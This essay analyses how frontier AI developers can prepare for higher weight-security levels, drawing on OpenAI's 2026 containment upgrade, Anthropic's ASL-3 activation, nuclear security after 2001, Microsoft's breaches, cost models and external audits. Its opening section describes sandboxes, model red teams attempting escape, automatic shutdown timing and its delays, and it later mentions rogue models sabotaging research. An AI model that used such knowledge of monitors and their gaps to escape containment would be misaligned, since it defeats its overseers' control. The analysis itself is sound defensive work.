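In September, OpenAI argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. By late October, it had decided that its frontier models would have no internet access during training, according to Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out standing rules for three stages: research, use by employees, and release to the public. A model can move to the next stage only if it and its safeguards pass a review.

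During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. 日本時事新聞 reports that a restricted sandbox limits what the model can access, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a boundary around the whole cluster blocks access to the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system calls the security staff and stops the job automatically.

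OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself fails. The halt happens in the software that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. The 35 seconds come from a temporary record of which jobs have permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

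This directly addresses the failure in September, but the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the job. With the September timings, the new system could have cut more than two hours from the incident, but not the 18 minutes before a person began looking at the alert.

These measures were mainly for containment and monitoring, and they do not show that OpenAI could protect its weights from a leading state. The company was trying to stop its models from escaping, and only some of the measures that do this also help against theft. Isolated networks and fewer permanent access rights make both escape and theft harder, but a system that halts a model's output does not stop an intruder from copying the weights from storage.

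The August 7 announcement mentioned stronger weight protection and encryption but gave no details. The rules for the second stage also seem inconsistent with SL5. Once employees start using a model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. Under the SL5 Standard, a protected model would sit behind an air gap and could reach none of these. OpenAI calls the move to ordinary use a large change in risk and monitors all use of the model, especially for attempts to send data out. In December, after all these changes, people familiar with OpenAI's security still placed it at or just below SL3.

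### Anthropic's early switch to ASL-3

Anthropic raised its security as a precaution, before anything had gone wrong. On May 22, 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the stricter of the two standards it then used. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its account of the decision, says the company had not established that the model crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but could not for Claude Opus 4.

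Anthropic had been working toward ASL-3 for 20 months, since the first version of its policy described the standard in September 2023. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3. Opus 4 followed 87 days later, which would probably have been too little time to meet the standard from scratch.

By then Anthropic had more than 100 security controls in place. Two people had to authorize access to the weights, staff computers could run only approved programs, and the company had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. It described these limits as preliminary and expected to tighten them. For the part of the standard that concerns misuse rather than theft, it had already published research on the filters that block questions about weapons and invited the public to try to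 defeat them.

Critics objected to what the standard covered. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirements about a week before announcing that it had met them. The revised policy, in force from May 14, no longer required protection against attempts to steal the model weights by employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. The standard had never covered attacks by states that specifically targeted the company.

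Anthropic had a case for the exclusion. An employee who handles the weights every day is one of the hardest people to stop from stealing them, and admitting a gap is better than claiming protection that doesn't exist. But the timing was bad because Anthropic changed its standard eight days before declaring that it had met it, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the result came from better security and how much from the change. RAND's SL3 includes defenses against insiders, so the exclusion also made ASL-3 weaker than anyone who confuses the two scales would expect.

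A developer can avoid this by committing to a list of attackers when it sets the trigger. If it later can't stop one of them, it can keep the standard unchanged and publish a dated exception, with a reason and a plan for closing the gap. Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders in August 2026, 15 months after the activation.

### Nuclear sites after September 2001

US nuclear regulators took much longer to agree on what kind of attacker to prepare for. They use a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including how many might come and what weapons and vehicles they might bring. The details are secret. After September 11, 2001, the old description was plainly too weak, but the sites had to act before a new one was ready.

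The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian plants, advised them to go to their highest level of security on the day of the attacks. Plants could do this quickly because it mostly meant more guards, more patrols and tighter control of the gates. The NRC then turned the emergency measures into requirements in stages:

- On February 25, 2002, about five and a half months after the attacks, it ordered interim measures such as extra barriers, more guard posts and vehicle checks farther from the reactors. Plants had until August 31 to complete them.
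- On April 29, 2003, almost 20 months after the attacks, it ordered plants to prepare for a stronger design basis threat. They had until October 29, 2004, to put their new security plans into effect.
- In March 2007, five and a half years after the attacks, it published the final rule that wrote the revised threat into its regulations, after Congress had required it to do so in 2005.

In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), GAO found that the plants had made substantial improvements. But by November 2005, after the plants' 2004 deadline, the NRC had staged mock attacks based on the new threat at only about a third of the sites. GAO therefore thought it was too early to conclude that all the plants could defend themselves.

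GAO also criticized how the NRC had chosen the threat to defend against. NRC staff had asked the industry to comment on a draft, and some of the staff's later changes appeared to reflect what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against rather than what terrorists might do. An AI developer that writes its own attacker description faces the same temptation more directly, because the people who estimate the threat report to the same chief executive as the people who would have to pay for the defense.

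The Department of Energy (DOE), which runs the nuclear weapons sites, had a similar experience even though it didn't have to negotiate with private owners. It also raised its alert level at once, but issued its new design basis threat only in May 2003. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004) gives three reasons for the 20 months:

- The intelligence agencies were late with the threat assessment on which DOE wanted to base its own.
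- DOE had a long process for reviewing and commenting on new policies.
- Officials argued sharply about how large a future attack might be, and about whether there was money to defend against it.

None of these involved construction. DOE initially gave its sites until the end of fiscal year 2006 to prepare to defend against the new threat. In October 2004 it again raised the level of threat that sites had to defend against, and set a new deadline of October 2008, seven years after the attacks.

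The temporary measures meanwhile wore people out. GAO found that the higher alert levels made security more visible at DOE sites but also tired the guards, made them harder to retain and cut into their training. DOE had mostly not tested whether the extra measures improved the sites' defenses. In April 2003, the NRC had to issue a separate order limiting guards' working hours at the civilian plants. A developer that keeps an emergency access freeze in place for months while it argues about the permanent standard can expect similar problems among its engineers.

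The nuclear record is an imperfect guide to AI. Guards and fences differ from code, and a regulator that has to treat dozens of sites fairly is slower than a company setting rules only for itself. The delay in describing the attacker is the part most relevant to AI, because a company also has to describe its attacker before it can choose shielding, chips or staff checks. RAND's experts still disagree about what would stop an OC5 operation. If a developer leaves that debate until after its trigger, the debate could easily take up its whole six months.

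### Microsoft after a state intrusion

Microsoft faced an attacker more like those that frontier AI developers need to prepare for. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email from 22 organisations, including the US Commerce Secretary's. They used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge proof that they had logged in. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, investigated the intrusion and published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

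The State Department spotted the intrusion in mid-June, and Microsoft blocked and replaced the key within about two weeks. Fixing the conditions behind the theft took much longer. The board found that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and had stopped replacing keys of this kind in 2021, after a manual replacement caused a major outage. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. The board concluded that the company's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

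Microsoft started a security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024. In late November 2023, Russian state hackers got into Microsoft's network through an old test account that lacked multifactor login. The company noticed them on January 12, 2024, and said in March that they had also reached some of its source code. The program had not yet covered the test account, and one missed account was enough to let the hackers in.

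Much of Microsoft's early work was finding and removing systems that were no longer used. By September 2024, it had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants (the separate spaces in its cloud where organizations keep their accounts and data). It had also issued 15,000 locked-down computers in three months to staff who work on its live systems. Buying and configuring computers was faster than changing services that customers relied on every day.

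In its April 2025 progress report, Microsoft said the effort had so far taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. The company had nearly completed five of the initiative's 28 objectives and made significant progress on 11. About 22 months after learning of the theft, it had moved the service that signs logins for consumer accounts into confidential computing, but was still moving the equivalent service for business accounts.

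These are Microsoft's own figures, and they measure how widely it had introduced its new controls rather than how well those controls would stop a state attacker. A frontier developer is far smaller and has fewer old systems, so it should need much less time to clean up, though it can't assume that the time will shrink in proportion to its staff. It still has to find the services that depend on an old key before replacing it. If this goes wrong, people may stop replacing keys, as happened at Microsoft.

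### What took days and what took years

| Case | Within days or weeks | Within months | A year or more | Why the slow part was slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Pausing risky work; first controls on Astra | Isolating research systems; moving workloads; a reliable way to stop them | Protection against a leading state, which these measures did not provide | It wrote requirements during the upgrade and had to clear each workload separately |
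| Anthropic, 2025 | Activation with the release of Opus 4 | Final preparations after the February warning | 20 months from first describing the standard to activating it | It had to build more than 100 controls, even for a limited set of attackers |
| Civilian nuclear plants, from 2001 | More guards and patrols; tighter gates | Interim barriers and vehicle checks | New security plans after three years; final rule after five and a half | The regulator had to settle the threat before plants could finish building |
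| Nuclear weapons sites, from 2001 | Higher alert level | Extra measures that tired the guards | New threat after 20 months; final deadline after seven years | Late intelligence, long reviews and arguments about money |
| Microsoft, from 2023 | Blocking and replacing the stolen key | Locked-down computers; removing unused accounts | Rebuilding its login systems | Old services depended on one another, and many had no obvious owner |

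The quick measures mostly involved halting an activity or adding guards. They required someone with the authority to order them, but no new buildings or designs. They were also the hardest to sustain, because pausing research costs money every day and tired guards leave. They gave the organisations time for the slower work, but the nuclear agencies spent much of that time arguing.

Anthropic's case is the best evidence that preparation helps, because its controls were in place on the day it released the model that needed them. Its target, ASL-3, was also the easiest, since it excluded the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop and required no shielded building or new chips. The case therefore supports preparing early, but it does not show whether six months would be enough to reach SL5.

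In three of the four cases, problems also appeared after the organization began relying on its new protection, or before anyone had fully tested it. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed three weeks after the large run restarted, Russian hackers found an account that Microsoft's overhaul had missed, and most nuclear plants went more than a year past their deadline without a mock attack under the new rules. Because activation time includes testing, OpenAI's upgrade took longer than the eight weeks from July 5 to the restart of its large run. It took at least 88 days, counting from July 5 to the end of the second pause on October 1, and it covered only containment on research computers the company already had.

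## What readiness costs and who bears it

OpenAI acknowledged that its 2026 upgrade was very costly but gave no dollar figure. A company that wants to budget for readiness has to estimate the cost from scattered figures, mostly from other industries. Four costs are worth separating because the company pays them at different times and can reduce them in different ways.

| Cost | When the company pays | Best public figure | What is missing |
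|---|---|---|---|
| Building the prerequisites | Years before the trigger | About $500 to more than $1,000 per square foot for secure rooms | The price of a shielded data hall, or of AI chips with all the protections SL5 needs |
| Keeping them working | Every year until the trigger | None for a whole site | The yearly cost of replacing chips, updating software and repeating checks on staff |
| Slower research before the trigger | From the day the first new rule applies | Monitoring that takes about 20 percent of the inference compute it covers | How much time researchers lose to reviews, drills and restricted access |
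| The change itself | During activation | A two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training | The value of the paused work |

The table excludes the continuing burden of working at SL5, because an unprepared company would also bear it once it reached that level.

### Building the prerequisites

A large secure room for classified work costs about $500 per square foot, and a small or complex one often costs more than $1,000, according to Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026). At those prices, 100,000 square feet would cost $50 million to $100 million. Everyone working on the construction must be a US citizen, and some need clearances, which limits the choice of contractors.

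*Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), an older budgeting tool from the US Army's engineering corps (USACE), starts with the price of an ordinary office and adds a percentage for each security feature. In its example of a 7,500-square-foot secure area in the United States, the extra construction adds 80 percent, and security during construction, including staff who watch the builders, adds another 90 percent, bringing the total to 2.7 times the price of a plain office. Radio shielding raises that to 3.5 times, and the highest risk rating, which requires closer supervision of the builders, raises it to 3.9 times.

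The guidance expired in 2014, so its dollar amounts are out of date, but the proportions are still useful. A developer that asks a contractor to price only thicker walls and better doors could miss about half of the extra cost. The proportions are probably too low for a data hall, which has far more pipes and cables passing through its shielding than an office.

Even so, the building may be a small part of the total cost. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) projects that a single large training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. IFP expects full-scale government sites at SL5 to cost tens of billions of dollars, presumably mostly for chips and power.

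A company should count only spending beyond its ordinary plans as the cost of readiness. Suppose it already plans to build a $10 billion data center, including $500 million for the structure, and security triples the cost of the structure. Readiness then adds $1 billion, or 10 percent, and the computers inside can do ordinary work until the trigger. If the company instead builds a small emergency site that sits idle, it has to count the full price, including the chips.

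Official approval costs money too. The best comparison is FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for US government use. Thirteen cloud providers estimated that their initial approvals had cost $300,000 to $3.7 million each, with an average of about $950,000, according to Security Boulevard's *GAO report details FedRAMP ATO challenges and costs* (2024). The agencies that sponsored services estimated their own costs at $12,000 to $706,000 per service.

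These figures are less reliable than they look. GAO's *Cloud Security*, the January 2024 report they come from, found that agencies and providers had not fully tracked their spending and had each chosen which costs to include. One department had no figures, and another had them for only 18 of the 37 services it sponsored. SL5 approval would cost more, because the complete SL5 Standard will include FedRAMP's strictest requirements and many others. But even ten times the average would be less than $10 million, far below the cost of the building. A developer will at least know its own costs if it opens a separate account for readiness on the first day.

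### How prepared sites decay

A prepared site goes out of date if nobody updates it, because AI software changes quickly. One tracker put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). At that pace, a site last updated a year ago would be about seven releases behind, and its reviewed and signed software might not run the current model.

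The chips also become inadequate for the largest training runs. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an estimate that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4-fold each year since 2016. If that continues, a site with just enough computing power for this year's largest run would have at most 42 percent of what next year's needs and 17 percent of what the following year's needs. This matters less for a site that only has to run a finished model.

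Staff also leave. If a company vets and trains 30 custodians and 15 percent leave each year, about 22 will remain after two years, and vetting each replacement may take eight months. Meanwhile, certificates expire, suppliers change their factories, and engineers change the main network without updating the secure site to match.

The company can lose its readiness this way without anyone deciding to give it up. In the earlier schedule, a company that had finished its building, equipment and vetting needed five months to activate. If the equipment becomes obsolete, the company must spend another three months installing replacements, so activation takes eight months. If the vetting lapses as well, activation takes 14 months. The building would still look finished, so managers could easily believe that they could activate in five months.

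The best protection against decay is to keep some real work at the site, such as running an older model for internal use. Broken software and missing staff then cause problems that somebody has to fix. The company should also compare its activation time across drills and spend maintenance money on whatever has made it longer.

Replacing chips will probably be the largest maintenance cost. If a small site holds $400 million of chips that stay useful for four years, the company has to set aside $100 million a year to replace them. It could spend less by moving newer chips in from its ordinary data centers, but it would have to inspect them first, and waiting until the trigger to move them would add to the activation time.

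### Slower research and the cost of the change

OpenAI has given the clearest public figure for the burden on research. It estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, though the percentage varies a lot from job to job. Inference here includes running a model during training and tests. The monitoring covers training and evaluations in which the company's stronger models use tools, and any use of Astra with tools.

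The 20 percent is measured against the computing power used by the monitored work, not OpenAI's total. If the monitored work used half of the company's compute, monitoring would add 10 percent to the total; if it used a tenth, 2 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI has not said what share of its compute the monitored work uses. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted by the blog thezvi that it had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring.

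The figure also covers only one measure. It doesn't include the time researchers spend getting code signed, waiting for a second person's approval or taking part in drills. Nobody seems to have measured this time at an AI company. If such rules slowed research by 2 percent, the company would lose about a week of research each year.

IFP argues that creating the option of SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress. This is fair for tools and buildings that a company has ready but doesn't yet use, but less so for dividing research into compartments or making a team work under SL5 rules for a month. A developer worried about speed can start with the preparations that cost only money, such as the buildings, and begin the disruptive ones on a small scale.

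During the change itself, the main cost is paused work. Suppose the paused jobs normally use $5 billion of chips with a useful life of four years. The chips lose about $3.4 million in value each day, so leaving them idle for two weeks would waste about $48 million, not counting any delay to the next model. A company can reduce the waste by using the chips for other work. While OpenAI's largest planned run was on hold, the company did smaller training runs and evaluations, which also helped it test its safeguards.

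### When readiness pays for itself

A version of the earlier test for false alarms gives a first idea of whether the preparation is worth its price. Here C is the yearly cost of readiness, m the number of months by which it shortens activation, and L the loss for each month that the higher security comes late. If p is the chance in any given year that the company will need the higher level, readiness pays when

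p > C ÷ (m × L).

Suppose readiness costs $500 million a year and cuts activation from 32 months to 5, as in the earlier schedule, so it saves 27 months. Suppose also that each month of delay costs $1 billion. (Both dollar figures are invented.) Readiness then avoids a loss of $27 billion, and the break-even chance is

0.5 ÷ 27 = about 1.9 percent a year.

If each month of delay costs $100 million, the break-even chance rises tenfold, to about 18.5 percent. A company that sees an even chance of needing SL5 within five years is in effect assuming a chance of about 13 percent a year, so it should prepare if a month of delay costs $1 billion but not if it costs $100 million.

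The loss per month is therefore the figure to scrutinize, and it depends on what the company would do while it waited. It could stop using the dangerous model, but at 49 days between releases it would miss about 17 release cycles in 27 months, which few companies would accept. More likely, it would keep running the model under its old security, and the monthly loss would be the chance of theft that month multiplied by the damage. A 2 percent chance and $50 billion of damage give the $1 billion in the example, while $5 billion of damage would give $100 million.

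A company should also apply the rule to each part of the preparation, because a good average can hide a bad purchase. Here is one invented way to divide the $500 million, with the months saved taken from the earlier schedule:

| Added in this order | Yearly cost | Months saved | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | $180 million | 18 | 1 percent |
| Vetting | $20 million | 6 | 0.3 percent |
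| Equipment | $300 million | 3 | 10 percent |
| All three | $500 million | 27 | 1.9 percent |

A company that puts the yearly chance at 5 percent should pay for the building and the vetting but hold off on the equipment, even though all three together pass the test. Its activation time would then be eight months. If it expects only six months between the trigger and the need, the calculation changes, because the last months saved get the protection in place on time and may be worth far more than the average month saved.

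The rule leaves out several other things:

- The higher security may fail. If there is only an even chance that it would stop the theft, the break-even chance doubles to 3.7 percent.
- A stolen model loses value. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that a fixed level of ability quickly becomes cheap to reproduce. If the monthly loss halved every eight months after the trigger, the 27 months would be worth about $6.8 billion instead of $27 billion, and the break-even chance would be 7.4 percent. But a developer keeps training better models, so the monthly loss could just as well rise.
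- Slower research belongs in the yearly cost. If a month of delayed research also costs $1 billion, a 2 percent slowdown adds $240 million a year and raises the break-even chance to 2.7 percent.
- Some preparation reduces the risk of theft immediately. A company that cuts the number of people who can copy its weights benefits even if the trigger never comes, which lowers the break-even chance.

The company also pays for a couple of years before it gets the full 27 months. With so many uncertain inputs, the difference between 1.9 and 3 percent is not meaningful. The rule is more useful for checking whether a decision depends on one doubtful assumption.

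### Why a company may spend too little

A company's financial loss from a security failure is smaller than the loss to the world. IFP gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in an American model for use in a future war. The company's profits don't suffer in peacetime, so it has little financial reason to prevent this. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could also wipe out years of a country's technological lead and worsen the race between countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a thief who releases or misuses a stolen model has none of the developer's reputational, legal and commercial reasons for care.

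Suppose the full loss is $1 billion a month, but the company bears only a tenth of it. The break-even chance is then 18.5 percent for the company and 1.9 percent for society as a whole. If the true chance is between the two, the preparation is worth its price to society, but the company loses money by paying for it. Better forecasts wouldn't fix this, because the company could estimate every number correctly and still decide against preparing.

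Competition makes the problem worse, since a rival that skips the preparation can put the same engineers and computing power into its next model. AI Lab Watch argues that the only company to adopt SL5 would become less competitive, except perhaps as the US government's preferred partner. It adds that a company can't easily demonstrate its security level, so each developer will reasonably worry that the others are doing less than they should.

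This argument is stronger for SL5 itself than for readiness. OpenAI has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI infrastructure, according to The Next Web. The $500 million in the example is a quarter of one percent of even $200 billion. A leading developer could afford that, but it would have more trouble giving up its best security engineers or accepting slower research. A smaller developer might struggle with the money too.

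OpenAI's August pause showed how exposed a company can feel when it slows down alone. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, while Anthropic, a direct competitor, kept going. Anthropic had argued days before the pause that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue. It may have been right, and its decision doesn't prove that it was spending too little on security. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but said that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

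OpenAI said it would not pass the cost of the monitoring on to customers, so its investors bear that cost. Researchers work more slowly and face more intrusive checks. If the company prepares too little and someone steals the model, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision.

A security requirement on every developer would remove much of the advantage of spending less on security. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control, and to intervene to shift incentives. OpenAI has an interest in this because it has already paid for some of the measures and its rivals may not have, but the proposal is still a sensible answer to the competition problem. It would also help address the harm to others if governments based the required level of security on the whole loss,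 not just the part developers bear.

### Readiness as an excuse for delay

One objection to this spending is that it lets a company look responsible without protecting anything. Managers can point to a secure building due in 2029 while today's weights stay on a network that a capable criminal could break into. This danger is real, because a distant project is easy to promise and AI Lab Watch expects developers to abandon even their current security plans if these prove too costly.

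The slow work and the urgent work mostly need different people. Stopping construction wouldn't get a company's login system repaired any sooner, because a construction crew can't repair it. A company that postponed building until its present security was perfect would probably never have the building in time. Some of the preparation is also urgent, such as finding forgotten copies of the weights and removing unused access.

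Fixing present weaknesses and doing long-term work do compete for experienced security engineers. A company should assign these engineers to present weaknesses first and use contractors for as much of the long-term work as it can. It should also set dates for both its current security level and its future activation time, and report on them together. If it keeps missing its dates for current security while the building stays on schedule, the objection holds for that company.

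### Preparing for a threat that may change

Another objection is that the money may go to defenses against the wrong threat. Thiergart herself asked in her 2025 talk why securing American models would still matter if China was catching up. A state that can train an equally good model has less reason to steal one. The main danger could also be a model that sabotages its developer's research, and defenses designed to keep outsiders out don't stop a model that already runs on the developer's systems.

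A state's ability to catch up by building its own models weakens the case for security less than it seems to. *Sovereign by necessity?* says that a determined state can always build last year's model. But that model is behind the ones its adversaries may have. A thief would want the newest abilities, which the higher security level protects. Sabotage also remains a motive for attack.

If the danger shifts to misaligned AI, much of the preparation will still be useful, as Thiergart and colleagues expect. An isolated network, a short list of people who can move the weights, and chips that run only approved code would hinder a rogue model as well as a spy. But if there is a 40 percent chance that the threat will change so much that the preparation saves nothing, the break-even chance in the main example rises from 1.9 to 3.1 percent. The company would then have reason to choose its preparations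 more carefully, but not to stop preparing.

The objection is strongest for measures that are expensive, slow and useful against only one kind of attacker. Radio shielding is the clearest case, since it protects mainly against someone listening nearby and has to go into the building before anyone knows whether that threat will matter. In USACE's cost model, shielding a square foot adds 80 percent of what a square foot of plain office costs. A developer unsure about this threat could shield only one hall, as long as it is large enough for the AI model the developer most needs to protect.

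## Checking from outside whether a developer is ready

A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on readiness will want governments, customers and investors to believe it is ready, but a developer that has spent nothing can also claim to be ready. Telling the two apart is harder than checking the security a company already has.

A tester can check a developer's present security by trying to steal a dummy file. Readiness is harder to check because it depends on what the developer would manage in the months after a decision it hasn't made yet. The only complete test is to activate the higher security level, which costs too much to repeat every year. Readiness also depends on suppliers the developer doesn't control and on managers who may hesitate when a product is at stake. It can be lost without anyone noticing as equipment ages and vetted staff leave.

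The company should state its claim precisely enough that a checker could prove it wrong. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. Apollo Research studies models that covertly work against their developers, but the method also suits claims about readiness. "We can raise our security quickly" is too vague to test, so the company could instead claim that "within six months of a decision, the weights of our best model will be at SL4, with these 8 workloads running and the other 32 switched off."

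### Evidence an outsider can check

| Evidence | How to check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finished long-lead items | Visit the site, read the shielding test reports and switch the equipment on | Whether the staff can run it |
| Contracts and delivery dates | Ask the suppliers whether the orders are firm and on time | Whether the parts will work when they arrive |
| Number of vetted staff | Read the files and compare the number with the shifts the site needs | Whether someone who passed works for a thief |
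| Timed drills | Choose the workload and watch the move | How staff would cope with moving everything at once |
| Tests by skilled attackers | Have them try to steal dummy weights from the finished parts | Whether a state with more time and money would succeed |
| A date for closing each gap | Compare the company's earlier dates with what happened | Whether the next date will hold |

A firm order with a penalty for late delivery is good evidence of readiness, while a letter in which a chipmaker "expects to support" a feature is very weak evidence. The checker should contact the supplier directly, because the developer may not know about a delay or may not want to mention it.

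An inspector who checks only a small sample of vetting files can miss incomplete ones. Suppose a company says it has vetted 30 custodians, but three of the files are incomplete. An inspector who reads 10 files at random has a 72 percent chance of finding at least one of the three. Since there are only 30 files, it makes sense to read them all.

Missed deadlines are useful evidence too. If a company promised to close its last ten security gaps in a total of 40 months and took 56, its work took 1.4 times as long as it said. A checker should then read a promise to finish vetting in 9 months as nearly 13. The checker can't make this correction if the company has no record of past deadlines, which is a good reason for companies to start publishing or at least recording them now.

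### A scoring sheet

A checker can score each part of the upgrade by how good the evidence is:

- 0: nothing beyond the company's word
- 1: a plan with dates and a budget
- 2: partly done, and an outsider has confirmed it
- 3: finished, and an outsider has seen it work

Next to each score, the checker writes down how many months of work remain after a trigger, using durations from the earlier worked schedule. For example, a hypothetical company has a secure building but no vetted staff, and claims it could reach SL5 in six months.

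| Part | What the checker finds | Score | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Finished, with good shielding tests | 3 | 0 |
| Equipment | On order, and the supplier confirms the date | 2 | 3 |
| Vetting | A general policy, but nobody vetted and no start date | 0 | 9 |
| Moving the work | An observer has timed several drills with an older model | 2 | 4 |
| Testing | An outside team has attacked the finished parts | 2 | 1 |
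| Authority to start | A signed procedure that staff have rehearsed | 3 | 0 |

Vetting is the longest job left before the move, so activation would take 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 months, more than twice what the company claims. Its score of 12 points out of 18 makes it look two-thirds ready despite this delay. The checker should therefore report the months and never the total score, because five strong parts can't make up for a missing one that everything else depends on.

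The scores show how reliable the estimate in months is. Where a part scores 0 or 1, the checker should also calculate the activation time using a bad-case duration for that part. If vetting could take 15 months, the activation time rises to 20 months. A fair verdict on this company is "14 to 20 months, because of vetting."

The verdict also shows how to fix the problem. If vetting starts in January 2027 and takes nine months, and the equipment is installed in that time, the company will have a five-month option from October 2027, or from April 2028 in the bad case. The checker should record both dates and return on the earlier one. Even a good result should expire within a year, or sooner if the company changes its main chips or loses several custodians.

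### What RAND learned from other industries

Someone still has to do this checking and have the power to insist on it. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied how the United States makes private companies protect dangerous or sensitive things. They refer to seven compliance regimes but list eight. The regimes cover nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services for government, and two kinds of sensitive information held by government contractors.

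The researchers found four elements that every regime needs:

- **Leadership and capacity.** The body in charge needs legal authority, expertise and enough staff. The electricity industry ran voluntary rules for years, and some companies didn't fully follow them until Congress added penalties in 2005.
- **Security requirements.** These can prescribe a measure, such as a type of encryption, or set an outcome and let the company choose how to reach it.
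- **Verification.** Someone has to find out whether companies do what the rules require.
- **Enforcement.** Regulators can fine a company, withdraw a license or contract, or publish its failures. In practice they mostly use these powers to get problems fixed.

The Defense Department at first let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors without multifactor login and with poor control of known flaws. Many contractors now need an independent assessment. The health department found similar problems when it began auditing on its own initiative instead of waiting for complaints. If companies overstate basic protections that an auditor can check quickly, their own estimates of activation time deserve even less trust.

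Outside checks can fail as well. Some of the scanning tools used for payment-card certificates missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses still got certificates. At the health department, the number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose. An AI regulator would have a more manageable job, with only a handful of frontier developers to watch, but it would have to compete with them for scarce specialists.

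For readiness, a rule that sets an outcome is better than one that prescribes measures. A rule such as "be able to reach SL4 within six months" lets each company decide what to build first. Mitch and colleagues warn that outcome-based rules take more judgment to enforce and leave companies room to underinvest, so the regulator has to review each company's plan.

### Four ways to run the checks

Mitch and colleagues sketch three possible regimes for AI developers and a voluntary alternative. The first three columns after the name give their ratings. Their designs don't test readiness, so the last column describes a way to add it.

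| Approach | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry | How it could test readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that government enforces | High | High | High | Inspectors visit the site and time a drill |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium | A tested activation time becomes a condition of the contract |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low | A public register lists present level and activation time |
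| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low | A company invites observers if it wants to |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments. They could not say which kind of regime works best because they had too little data on how secure companies actually are under the existing ones. Few of their interviewees worked at AI companies at the time.

Under the government-enforced regime, Congress would give an agency in the Commerce Department power over developers, with the strictest rules for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would submit security plans and undergo inspections and government attack tests. A developer that failed would get a corrective action plan with deadlines, for instance 30 days for a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one. If it missed the deadlines, it could be fined or have to stop training.

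The corrective plan is a good model for readiness because it sets a date for closing every gap. The deadlines would have to be longer, since a shielded building can't be built in 90 days. The agency would therefore need to set milestones, such as a signed contract or a finished outer wall. The security standard would also have to change, because the researchers had in mind roughly SL3 to SL4, and a company could fully comply with that and still have no way to reach SL5.

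The federal-use regime would extend FedRAMP to AI developers. It would need no new law, and its top tier, for models that handle secret data, corresponds to SL5. It wouldn't cover developers that don't sell to the government. Authorizations might last two years, which is too long to go between checks of readiness, although developers would also be reassessed after major model updates.

An industry body could write more practical rules because its members know the technology, but they would also be voting on rules they would have to pay to follow. A readiness file shows where a company is weak and when it expects to catch up, so rival members shouldn't see it. Independent auditors would have to keep the details confidential and give the body only the result.

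The voluntary approach burdens developers the least and can start immediately, but it gives outsiders the least information because a company that knows it isn't ready can decline the check. The government-enforced regime fits the problem best because much of the harm from a theft falls on people outside the company. Until Congress acts, a condition in federal contracts is the most realistic way to get independent checks.

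### What the law asks for now

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including for models they use only internally. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or copying. The law sets no minimum level of security and doesn't require a plan to reach a higher level.

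Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that writes "SL4 within six months" into its framework could therefore be fined for missing that target, while one that promises "appropriate" security probably won't be. This gives lawyers a reason to remove the commitments that an outsider could check.

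New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under that agreement, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The act also sets no deadline for reaching stronger security.

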